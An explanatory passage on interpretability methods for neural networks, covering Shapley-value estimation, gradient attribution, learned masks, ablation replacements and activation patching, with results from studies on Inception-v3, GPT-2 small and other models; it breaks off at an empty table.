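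In a large study, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) analysed Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million individual cells. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, had learned to pick out patterns, called features, from Geneformer's residual stream. Many features correspond to known biological processes, such as cell division. Kendiukhov set features to zero and measured how the features in later layers changed, not how well the model performed a task.

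Kendiukhov first ablated each of the 4,065 sufficiently active features in one layer and found 1,393,850 significant effects on three later layers. Earlier work had tested only 30 features in the layer, chosen because they had well-established biological labels. Eight of the 20 features with the most effects had no label, so choosing features by label would have missed them.

Kendiukhov then tested eight groups of three features in 200 cells, ablating the features singly, in pairs and all together. Of 5,000 three-way effects on later features, 4,703 (94.1 per cent) were smaller than the sum of the single effects and only seven were clearly greater. On average, the joint effect was 74 per cent of the sum for pairs and 59 per cent for groups of three. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant and has no logic gates that need several features at once.

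The data don't support this conclusion. A gate that needs three features would produce the same pattern, because removing any one of them would stop it and removing the other two as well would do no further harm. The joint effect would then be a third of the sum of the individual effects. Features that could substitute for one another would produce joint effects greater than the sum, and these were almost absent. Each group also combined features from layers 0, 5 and 11, so the earlier features may have acted through the later ones.

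One of the eight groups combined features for DNA repair with features for cell division. Its joint effect was 56 per cent of the sum of the features' individual effects, slightly less than the average for groups with a single biological role. If the low percentages came from several features carrying the same biological information, a mixed group should be closer to 100 per cent. This result is another reason to doubt that explanation, though it comes from only one group.

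Kendiukhov's method also overstates how many joint effects are less than additive, because it ignores the direction of each effect. Suppose ablating one feature raises a later feature by 1 and ablating another lowers it by 1. If the effects are additive, ablating both changes the later feature by 0. But the sizes of the two effects sum to 2, so the method counts the result as less than additive. If the directions of three effects were random, up to three quarters of additive results could be miscounted this way. The observed share is higher, at 94 per cent, so some of the features probably do interact, but we can't tell how many from this percentage.

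## How can contributions be estimated in networks with thousands of parts?

The image classifier Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters and therefore 2^17,216 lesion configurations, a number with 5,183 digits. Nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of these, so Shapley values for a network of this size are always estimates. Many researchers only need to know which few parts matter most, which takes much less computation than estimating every part's value.

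### Sampling random orders

A part's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all possible orders of restoring the parts, so a random sample of orders can be used to estimate it. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, describe a procedure that requires no knowledge of how the system works. The experimenter disables all the parts, restores them one at a time in a random order, and measures performance at the start and after each step. Each change in performance is one marginal contribution of the part just restored. The experimenter then repeats this with new random orders and averages each part's contributions.

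Adding N elements one at a time in a given order takes N + 1 tests and gives a marginal contribution for every element. These contributions always add up to the total rise in performance, so the estimates have the right total after a single order. For the lamp with two batteries, the order A, C, B gives the lamp a value of 1 and each battery 0. These individual values are wrong even though their total is correct, so a correct total doesn't show that enough orders were sampled.

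Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) point out in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* that the same configuration can occur in several orders, so each new order needs fewer new tests. Eight elements have only 256 possible configurations. In Inception-v3 the saving is negligible, because two random orders will hardly ever share a configuration other than the fully intact and fully disabled ones.

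### How many orders are enough?

Battery A contributes 1 in a sixth of all orders and 0 in the rest. An estimate from 100 random orders has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so it will usually fall between 0.13 and 0.20. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many orders.

For a real network nobody knows in advance how an element's marginal contributions vary. Maleki and colleagues therefore use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution and needs only the range r between the smallest and largest possible contribution. To keep the error within ε, except with probability δ, the number of orders m must satisfy

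m ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

If performance lies between 0 and 1, restoring an element can change it by anything from −1 to 1, so r is 2. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, this gives

m ≥ 4 × ln(40) / (2 × 0.0001) ≈ 73,778

The number is high because the inequality allows for the worst case. Maleki and colleagues show that σ²/(δε²) orders are enough if the variance σ² of the contributions is known. An element whose contributions have a standard deviation of 0.1 then needs only 2,000 orders. They criticise an earlier method by Castro and colleagues for using the central limit theorem, which is exact only for infinitely large samples and leaves an error of unknown size in smaller ones.

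Hoeffding's bound applies to one element at a time. To be 95 per cent confident about all 17,216 filters at once, one can divide the 5 per cent risk of error among them. This raises the number of orders to about 269,000, less than four times the number needed for one filter. Each order takes over 17,000 tests, so the total is about 4.6 billion tests.

Even then, an error of 0.01 would be far too large, because Inception-v3 classified about 74 per cent of test images correctly, and if all filters contributed equally, each would have a value of about 0.00004. Reducing the error to 0.0001 would require 10,000 times as many orders.

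In small systems, far fewer orders than Hoeffding's inequality requires seem to be enough. For 1,000 orders, the inequality guarantees only an error below 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1. But for the simulated brain in *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks*, estimates from 1,000 and 10,000 orders had a correlation of 1. Fakhar and Hilgetag also found that 1,000 orders gave results consistent with larger samples for their game-playing network, although they warn that other systems may need more. These comparisons suggest that the estimates are reliable for the largest contributors, but a few large values can produce a very high correlation even if the ranking of the small ones is mostly noise.

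Researchers can also reduce the error by choosing the sample more carefully. Maleki and colleagues propose stratified sampling, which draws separately from groups of similar coalitions, such as those of the same size. Another method, paired sampling, tests every coalition together with its complement, the elements it leaves out. Running each order forwards and then backwards produces these pairs. If elements interact only in pairs, as the two parts that inhibit each other do, one order and its reverse give exact Shapley values, because each partner of an element comes before it in exactly one of the two orders.

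### Predicting untested configurations

A predictor trained on some configurations can predict the scores of others. Zavaglia and colleagues call the method "predicted MSA" when the predictor fills in every missing configuration, and "estimated MSA" when the calculation uses only a random sample of orderings. They consider estimated MSA suitable for networks of up to about 100 elements, the size that *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* reached in 2006.

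Researchers can check a predictor by leaving out each tested configuration in turn and predicting its result from the others. In this test, Kaufman and colleagues explained 79.6 per cent of the variation in the yeast results and 65 to 80 per cent in the worm results, depending on the chemical. The test gives little evidence of how well the predictor works for kinds of damage that the data don't include.

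With thousands of elements, the full table would be too long to add up, even if a predictor could fill it in perfectly. The predictor must therefore have a form whose Shapley values can be calculated directly. According to *ShapleyOG* (2026), the Shapley values of a weighted sum are just its coefficients, those of a polynomial are still manageable to calculate, and more flexible predictors need special methods.

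*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) offers a correction for predictors with a consistent bias. Actual performance is the predicted performance plus the prediction error, so by the additivity axiom an element's Shapley value is its value in the predictions plus its value in the errors. The method calculates the first exactly and estimates the second by sampling. The result is correct on average even if the predictor is bad, and a good predictor leaves errors small enough that a modest sample is sufficient.

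The predictor's errors must be measured on configurations it has not seen, or they will look too small. The method therefore splits the data, trains on one part and measures errors on another, then swaps the parts. The number of tests it needs grows in proportion to the number of elements, N, rather than as 2^N. Its experiments used 40 tests per element, which would come to about 690,000 tests for Inception-v3.

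Most of these methods choose configurations without considering which elements have looked important so far. *ShaplEIG* (2026) treats the choice as an experimental design problem, using earlier results to help decide what to test next. This is most useful when each test takes a lot of time or resources.

### Skipping tests

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou estimated the contributions of all 17,216 filters in Inception-v3. For each random order, they started with the intact network and removed filters one by one. After they had removed about a tenth of the filters, the network could hardly classify anything, and removing more made no difference. They therefore stopped there and recorded a contribution of zero for the remaining filters in that order. This truncation eliminated more than 90 per cent of the tests in each order.

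The cut-off for Inception-v3 was an accuracy of 10 or 20 per cent (the paper gives both figures). For SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters that classified faces as male or female, it was 60 per cent, which is roughly what a program would score on those faces by always giving the more common answer.

Ghorbani and Zou also stopped sampling filters whose rank was already clear, because they wanted to find the 100 filters with the highest Shapley values and didn't need exact values for those near the bottom. Their method is a multi-armed bandit algorithm, named after the problem of a gambler who tries to find the best-paying slot machines using as few coins as possible.

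For each filter, the algorithm keeps a running average of its marginal contributions and a confidence interval around it. After every order, it finds the hundredth-highest average. If a filter's whole interval lies above or below that value, it is almost certain whether the filter is in the top 100, so only the remaining filters need more samples. On SqueezeNet, this took 8.7 per cent of the samples that ordinary sampling needed, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.988.

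The analysis of Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. It used about 3,000 orders, most of which stopped after fewer than 1,500 removals, so it involved roughly 4.5 million tests. (The paper says 45 million, which doesn't match its other figures.)

With only 3,000 samples per filter, the formula for the confidence intervals can't give a margin below about 0.002, while the intended tolerance was 0.0001, so the intervals alone can't determine which filters rank around hundredth. The values are also no longer guaranteed to add up to the network's performance, because different filters' values are averaged over different orders. Neither problem matters much for finding the top few filters. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) treats that as a separate problem from estimating every value, with its own measures of success. If every estimate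 were too high by 0.05, for example, the ranking would still be correct.

### Critical filters in image classifiers

Ghorbani and Zou checked the ranking by removing the highest-scoring filters from Inception-v3:

| Filters removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Top 10 | 38% |
| Top 20 | 8% |
| 20 at random | no change |

Twenty filters are about 0.1 per cent of the network. The result shows that the intact network depends heavily on a few filters, but these aren't necessarily where it recognises objects. More of the top 100 were in early layers, where filters respond to simple properties such as colour and texture. Every later layer relies on their output, so damage there may affect recognition of any object.

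Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that matter for one kind of object. Removing the top 40 filters for zebras or carousels, for example, sharply reduced the network's ability to recognise that object but left its overall accuracy intact, partly because they had first excluded the 20 per cent of filters that contribute most to overall accuracy. Ranking filters by Shapley value identified critical ones more effectively than ranking them by single lesions, the size of their weights or the strength of their responses. One filter that was critical for recognising dumbbells responded to people with visible arms, presumably because such people often appear in photographs of dumbbells.

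The performance score can also measure a fault. SqueezeNet correctly classified 98 per cent of its celebrity test images, but only 54.7 per cent of the black women in a set of photographs balanced by sex and race. Ghorbani and Zou calculated each filter's contribution to accuracy on half of the balanced set and removed the filters with the most negative contributions. On the other half, accuracy for black women rose to 81.9 per cent, and overall accuracy rose from 84.9 to 91.7 per cent. Accuracy on the celebrity images fell only slightly.

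They used the same approach against adversarial attacks, tiny changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. Removing 16 filters from Inception-v3 reduced the success rate of one attack from nearly 100 to 0.1 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74 to 67 per cent. But an attacker who knew which filters were missing could still design a new attack, so the filters were necessary for the original attack but not for fooling the network in general.

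Both repairs worked without retraining, so the scores are useful whatever the filters do. Repairing SqueezeNet this way does not show that the removed filters contained its bias, because they may have lowered accuracy only because of how later filters used their output.

### Digits, experts and faces

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues applied MSA to several kinds of network. In small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, regularisation (usually a penalty on large weights during training) concentrated the contributions in a few neurons. The training method can therefore affect how localised a function is, even when the task stays the same.

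Ghorbani and Zou found a different effect with dropout, another form of regularisation. They trained a second SqueezeNet while switching off a random half of its filters at each step. Its Shapley values were closer to zero, and its performance fell less when its most valuable filters were removed, presumably because dropout encourages redundancy. Removing the top 30 filters still destroyed its performance.

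The largest network that Dixit and colleagues studied was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 mixture-of-experts layers of eight experts each. They kept the number of elements manageable by treating the 256 experts as the elements, rather than the model's tens of billions of weights. Losing a single expert lowered the model's score by 16 points on a scale of 100. If all the experts mattered equally and independently, losing one would lower it by less than half a point.

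Dixit and colleagues also removed experts and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. Such tests are important because most of the configurations used to calculate a Shapley value are missing many experts, whereas someone who wants to shrink or edit a model will usually remove a few from an intact one. Because the elements are experts instead of neurons, a high score can't show which of an expert's thousands of neurons are responsible.

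One study calculated how much each element of a face-generating network contributed to every pixel, which gave a map for each element. Each run of a lesioned network produces a whole picture, so thousands of pixels require no more lesions than a single score would. By the efficiency axiom, the maps add up to the difference between the intact network's picture and the picture made with every element disabled. If an element's map is bright around the mouth, the element changes those pixels on average, but this doesn't show that it represents mouths, particularly since many of the damaged networks may no longer produce anything like a face.

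All this is slow. Their 1,000 random orders took nearly nine days on one graphics processor.

### Averaging over broken networks

The Shapley value gives equal weight to every coalition size, which is a drawback in a network as fragile as Inception-v3. In roughly nine orders out of ten, a given filter is removed when the network is already useless, so its contribution there is zero.

Nearly all of a filter's Shapley value comes from networks that keep at least 90 per cent of their filters. The value is about a tenth of the filter's average effect in those networks, but this scaling doesn't distort the ranking. Although the formula seems to cover every level of damage, the score provides little information about what a filter could do in a heavily damaged network. In practice, it is close to what Shah and colleagues measured when they removed a random 5 or 10 per cent of a network's components.

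It also makes sampling inefficient. Truncation avoids testing networks that no longer work, but an order still gives no information about the filters that come after the cutoff. With 3,000 orders, each filter of Inception-v3 has only about 300 marginal contributions measured in a network that still works.

Some methods for reducing error may do badly on Inception-v3. One is to test each coalition together with its complement. At least one of the two is always missing half or more of the filters, so at least one test in every pair is wasted. Many estimators also favour very small and very large coalitions, because each of these has a higher weight in the Shapley formula than a middle-sized one. Of these, only the very large coalitions would be informative about Inception-v3.

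A network that fails gradually causes a different problem. Suppose a language model missing most of its experts still gets a few answers right, more or less by luck. If an expert makes this model slightly better or worse, that change counts as much toward the expert's estimated contribution as a change in a nearly intact model. Leaving out the heavily damaged coalitions, as Ofir-Geva and colleagues do, would avoid this, but it would require deciding how much damage is too much.

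### Gradients instead of lesions

It is much cheaper to predict the effect of a lesion than to carry it out. The gradient of a network's output shows how much the output would change if a component's activity changed very slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can find this slope for every component in one backward pass. Multiplying the slope by the change in activity that a lesion would cause gives a prediction:

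predicted effect = (normal activity − replacement activity) × slope

In activation patching, researchers replace a component's activity on one input with its activity on a contrasting input and measure the change in output. This needs a separate run for every component, so they often use a gradient version called attribution patching instead. *CircuitKIT* (2026) explains that attribution patching covers all the components with one forward and one backward pass. But it assumes that the output changes linearly with each component's activity.

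The gradient can miss the batteries in the lamp device, just as single lesions do. Suppose that each part can work at any strength from 0 to 1, and that the brightness is C × (A + B − A × B), which agrees with all eight results of the original device. With every part at full strength, the slope is 0 for each battery and 1 for the lamp.

Integrated gradients, a more careful method, averages the slope along a path instead of measuring it at one point. If all three parts of the device rise together from 0 to 1, battery A's slope at strength t is t × (1 − t), which averages 1/6. The lamp's slope averages 2/3. These averages are exactly the Shapley values, and computing them takes one pass along the path and no lesions. Real networks seldom respond to partial strength this simply, and the path for a language model usually runs between two inputs, so the match with Shapley values won't be exact.

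Ghorbani and Zou compared their method with neuron conductance, which applies integrated gradients to individual neurons:

| Test | Shapley values | Neuron conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed to reduce Inception-v3 to chance | 30 | about 60 |
| Accuracy on carousels after removing the top 20 filters for them | 8% | 40% |
| SqueezeNet's accuracy on the balanced photographs after repair (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
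| Inception-v3's accuracy on unaltered images after removing filters that an attack relies on (74% before) | 67% | 53.2% |

Conductance did worse on every test and was hardly any faster, taking 19 hours instead of 21. The comparison dates from 2020, and gradient methods have since improved.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests how well methods find the components that a language model needs for a task. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares a range of methods on the benchmark's 12 pairings of a model with a task, where the tasks include arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. In one comparison on arithmetic, the simple gradient method scored 0.14, while integrated gradients scored at least 0.91. Single interventions produced rankings similar to those of the best methods. The rankings from the weak gradient methods differed from these mostly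 in where they placed MLP blocks, rather than attention heads.

Noise seems to be part of the problem. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition based on the same benchmark, found that combining several methods and discarding components with unstable contributions each worked particularly well.

Another shortcut is to measure how much each component adds directly to the final output. *reward-lens* (2026) tested this on reward models, which score a language model's answers to guide its training. In one of them, the MLP blocks in layers 29 to 31, near the end, made the three largest direct contributions to the helpfulness score, but patching them had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the MLP blocks in layers 0 and 1 and the attention in layer 0.

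These results are compatible, because early components act mainly through later ones and a direct reading leaves out such indirect effects. But the patching result is itself ambiguous, because disturbing the first layer of a model can disrupt everything after it, including processing unrelated to helpfulness.

### Learned masks

One can also find the important components by training a mask, which assigns each component a number between 0 and 1. A value of 1 leaves the component's activity unchanged, and 0 replaces it completely. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to preserve the network's behaviour while keeping as few components as possible. Earlier versions balanced performance against a penalty for each component kept, and needed a new training run for each subset size.

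Matryoshka Attribution, a method by Arora and colleagues, learns a single ranking of components, whatever number of them is kept. Each training step picks at random the number of components to keep, k. It then computes a mask whose values add up to k and favour the components with the highest current scores, runs the model, and adjusts the scores to improve the result. The method is named after Russian nesting dolls because each smaller set of components is contained in the next larger one.

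Every value of k is equally likely, just as every coalition size has equal weight in the Shapley value. But the Shapley value averages over random coalitions, while Matryoshka Attribution tests each component mainly alongside others that already rank highly, so it tests far fewer random combinations that don't work. After a single training step, its scores are equivalent on average to a form of integrated gradients, and further training improves them.

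The costs of these methods differ enormously. For a network with 10,000 components, they are roughly:

| Method | Runs of the network |
|---|---|
| Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, without truncation | 10 million |
| Single lesions or patches | 10,000 |
| Learned mask, 5,000 training steps | 5,000 forward and backward |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward and backward |
| Simple gradient | 1 forward and backward |

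Matryoshka Attribution came first on the benchmark's leaderboard with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark calculates the score by keeping a share of the highest-ranked components, from 0.1 to 100 per cent, and replacing the activity of the rest with their activity on a contrasting input. It then measures the gap between the model's outputs for the correct token and a wrong one, divides it by the same gap in the intact model, and averages the results over the different shares.

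A method that exactly reproduced the intact model's preference at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the reduced models preferred the correct token more than five times as strongly as the intact model did. Matryoshka Attribution learns to maximise this preference, so it can raise its score by dropping components that oppose the correct answer. That is useful for improving a model's performance on a task, but an explanation of the intact model would need to include those components because they are part of how it works.

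Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no upper limit, depends mostly on large subsets, and is about 0.25 even for a random ranking. They therefore added a measure that gives more weight to small subsets and counts how often the model prefers the correct token. On this measure, Matryoshka Attribution came first or was close behind integrated gradients, depending on which components they used as elements. Its advantage over integrated gradients, which takes much less compute, is thus smaller than on the leaderboard.

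Neither measure tests whether a method divides credit as the Shapley value does. For the lamp device, the best ranking for keeping the light on with as few parts as possible puts the lamp and either battery at the top and the other battery last, even though the two batteries are identical and have the same Shapley value.

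## How does the way a part is removed change the result?

The later components of a network compute with whatever numbers reach them, so an experimenter who disables a component has to choose what it will send instead, and that choice can change which components look important. Among the studies described so far, Shah and colleagues set a component's output to zero, Kim and colleagues used an average over other images, and the benchmark that Matryoshka Attribution topped uses the component's activity on a contrasting input.

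### A sentence with two names

Much of the evidence comes from one small task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave the language model GPT-2 small unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". The performance score is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. The intact model averaged 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

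GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and Wang and colleagues traced the task to a circuit of 26 of these 144 heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others, called S-inhibition heads, use this signal to steer attention away from "John". Three name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. They are labelled 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, where the number before the point is the layer. Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

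### What to put in its place

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later components may rely on the average output as a fixed offset. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 9 and 11, and a later neuron subtracts 10 from it. Setting the activation to zero then causes a far larger change than any input could. According to Li and Janson, *Neuron Shapley* avoided this problem by using average outputs instead of zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with averages for the same reason.

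How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the network. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the performance lost through zero and mean ablation of the same units. The two losses correlated at 0.988 or higher in five language models, whose average activations are close to zero. In GPT-2, on which researchers have tested many of these methods, the averages are often far from zero and the correlation was only 0.541.

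Mean ablation replaces a component's activity with its average over a set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set affects the result. Every sentence in the indirect-object task repeats a name, so an average over such sentences would still carry the signal that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three different names.

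Mean ablation can only test whether differences in a component's response to different inputs matter. If the lamp and its two batteries work the same way in every test, their average activity is their normal activity, so mean ablation changes nothing and all three parts would score 0.

Resample ablation replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input. The replacement is at least a value that the component really produces, but it carries information about the wrong input. An experimenter can use that information by choosing the other input deliberately. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Substituting activity from "The Louvre is in" reveals the components that deal with the landmark, and substituting activity from an Italian version of the sentence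 reveals those that deal with the language. The method does not reveal components that treat the two inputs alike, even if the model could not answer without them.

Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least harm. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, wanted to know how well a model could perform if a component told it nothing about the input. They argue that other replacements mix two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts it in a state it never met in training. For a component A, the replacement a* is

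a* = argmin_a E[loss(output with A set to a, normal output)]

where E is the average over the inputs for the task. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average loss of a mixture can't be lower than the loss of its best member. In practice, Li and Janson search for a* by gradient descent.

The comparison covered the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small in the indirect-object task. The last column of the table shows how well each method's ranking agreed with the ranking from a matched sentence that used different names.

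| Replacement | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with matched sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Activity on a random input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from the value the experimenter inserted rather than from what was lost. But optimal ablation, like mean ablation, can't detect anything the component does identically on every input, because the constant that replaces the component can supply it. A low loss therefore doesn't mean that the network could do without the component.

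Replacing a part's output with misleading output from another prompt can provide evidence that setting it to zero does not. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) tried both methods on each attention layer and MLP block in GPT-2 small while the model recalled facts. The first MLP block ranked ninth of 24 when its output was zeroed but first when its output was swapped. The model normally completed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". With the block's output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell from first to 95th among the model's predictions.

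Guo and colleagues then varied the sentence that supplied the replacement. The effect of swapping, measured as the average squared change in the score divided by twice the score's variance, was 0.214 when the two sentences differed in both subject and type of question. It fell to 0.081 when only the subject differed, but only to 0.172 when only the type of question differed. The block apparently carries more information about the type of question than about the subject. Li and Janson would call much of this effect spoofing, and the effect does overstate what the model loses without the block. But wrong information from the block could change the score only if later layers used information from it, so the swap reveals a role that zero ablation understated.

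Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat zero, mean and resample ablation as uncalibrated doses of the same change.

### States that the network never enters

Experiments on DINOv3, a transformer that processes images, clearly show that an implausible replacement value can itself cause damage. Besides its tokens for patches of the image, DINOv3 has four register tokens, which belong to no patch and can store information about the whole image. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) found that zeroing the registers reduced classification accuracy from 62.0 to 25.4 per cent, but accuracy stayed at about 62 per cent when they filled the registers with averages, random noise of the usual size, or values from other images.

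Zero ablation shows that the network needs something in the registers, but it does not show that the network needs the information they hold about the particular image. Replacing activity with an average can still reveal that a component is needed. DINOv3 has another token that summarises the whole image, and replacing its activity with an average reduced accuracy to 0.1 per cent, the same as zeroing it.

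Realistic values can also combine into an unrealistic state. Suppose the activations of two neurons, plotted as a point, always fall within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. One input produces (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1). If an experimenter combines the first neuron's value from the first input with the second neuron's value from the second input, the result is (1, 1), which is √2 from the origin and so outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce a state outside the normal range unless that range is a box aligned with the neurons' axes.

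The unusual state that patching creates is often harmless, because later layers may ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues worry about cases where it activates a pathway that is dormant in normal operation. The patched network may then behave as the experimenter predicted, but by a route that the intact network never uses.

A good control for an ablation is a disturbance of the same size in the same place. Mean ablation changes each number in a component's output by some amount. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, shuffled these amounts among the numbers, so that the disturbance was unrelated to what the component had computed. In the smallest version of the image classifier MambaVision, real ablations of single blocks did about the same damage as shuffled ones, with an average difference between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage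 points of accuracy (a 90 per cent interval). In another classifier, DeiT-Small, real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than shuffled ones.

The comparison makes DeiT-Small look slightly better than it should, because single ablations did little damage in MambaVision to begin with, about a third of a point on average. MambaVision's blocks do compute something useful, but their content is probably redundant, so single ablations made it look unimportant. Removing all blocks of one type did up to 8.4 times as much damage as the single ablations added together, a ratio that shuffled disturbances did not come close to matching.

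### Corrupting one part or restoring one

Activation patching needs two inputs, a clean one that the model answers correctly and a corrupted one that it doesn't. An experimenter can run the model on the clean input and replace one component's activity with its activity from the corrupted input, to see whether this breaks the behaviour. Or they can run the model on the corrupted input and replace one component's activity with its activity from the clean input, to see whether this restores the behaviour. Researchers call these methods noising and denoising, but "corrupting" and "restoring" describe them better, since neither has to involve noise.

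Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two experiments are not symmetric. The table shows why, using systems in which two parts, A and B, feed an output. In an OR, either part is enough, as with the two batteries when the lamp is in place. In an AND, the output needs both. In the third system, each part contributes half of the output.

| System | Both clean | Only A corrupted | Only A restored | Both corrupted | Corrupting effect of A | Restoring effect of A |
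|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Half from each | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Corrupting misses both parts of the OR, and restoring misses both parts of the AND. Single-lesion analysis gave each battery a score of 0 because it is a corrupting experiment. Part A has a Shapley value of 1/2 in all three systems.

Heimersheim and Nanda call a restored component sufficient for the behaviour, but only in the weaker sense that neuroscientists often use, because the other components are still running, though on the wrong input. A restored component also carries the results of all the earlier steps. In their hypothetical circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Corrupting either one breaks the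 behaviour, but restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", while restoring the head alone does nothing because "Peace" is still missing.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the connections in GPT-2 small by both corrupting and restoring them. They classified a connection as part of an AND if they found it only by corrupting, as part of an OR if they found it only by restoring, and as additive if they found it both ways. Further ablations were consistent with these labels. Removing one connection from an OR had little effect, and removing a second connection from an AND added little to the damage from the first. On the indirect-object task, the inputs to an OR nearly always came from heads with the same role, while the inputs to an AND usually came from heads with different roles.

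The labels depend on how many connections each experiment is allowed to keep. If the corrupting experiment keeps far more than the restoring one, some additive connections will look like parts of an AND, so Chen and colleagues had both keep the same number. Their circuits from combining the two experiments reproduced the model's behaviour no better than ordinary ones, but they were more complete, since removing them from the model did more damage.

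The result also depends on how the input is corrupted. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted the second "John" in the indirect-object task, either by adding random noise to its representation or by replacing it with "Mary", and then restored heads one at a time. The two methods picked out different sets of heads. With noise, head 0.10 seemed to hurt performance, although it normally helps detect the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupts this early head, and they recommend replacing words because the input is still an ordinary sentence.

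### The interaction hidden in a patch

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out exactly how the two experiments differ. For a component M, they compare four runs of the model:

- Y(clean), with everything clean
- Y(clean, M corrupted)
- Y(corrupted, M clean)
- Y(corrupted), with everything corrupted

The corrupting effect is Y(clean) − Y(clean, M corrupted), and the restoring effect is Y(corrupted, M clean) − Y(corrupted). Subtracting one from the other gives

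corrupting effect = restoring effect + interaction

interaction = Y(clean) − Y(corrupted, M clean) − Y(clean, M corrupted) + Y(corrupted)

For the OR the interaction is 0 − 1 = −1, and for the AND it is 1 − 0 = +1. This is the standard interaction between two players, here the component and everything that bypasses it. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around every component. If these are the only two players, the component's Shapley value is the average of its corrupting and restoring effects, so calculating it requires measuring both.

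The size of the interaction depends on how far the change of input moves the component, how far it moves the bypass, and how curved the rest of the computation is. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write it as

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

where δ_M and δ_B are the changes in the component's output and in the bypass, and H contains the second derivatives of the performance score, averaged over the states between the four runs. Suppose the score is m × b, and the change of input moves both m and b from 3 to 1. The four runs score 9, 3, 3 and 1, so the corrupting effect is 6, the restoring effect is 2 and the interaction is 4. If the clean values were 2 instead of 3, the interaction would be only 1. If the score were m + b, it would be 0 however large the changes were, because a sum has no curvature.

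The two effects should therefore agree when the clean and corrupted inputs are very similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of several models by each effect and correlated the rankings:

| Task and model | Change to the input | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small | one word from singular to plural or back | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | the two names swapped | 0.919 |
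| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | all names replaced with three different ones | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 medium | all names replaced with three different ones | 0.15 |

The results of corrupting attention heads and of restoring them have a correlation of 0.15, so the two methods will produce almost unrelated lists of the most important heads, even with the same model and sentences.

Researchers often test their methods on small transformers that a program called Tracr has compiled from written instructions, so they know the correct circuits. In 99 of 129 such networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component or pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so the effects of a component and its bypass usually just add together. A method can therefore do well on these networks without having to handle interactions.

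In GPT-2 small, the average effects on the logit difference show how each experiment goes wrong:

| Head | Role | Corrupting effect | Restoring effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
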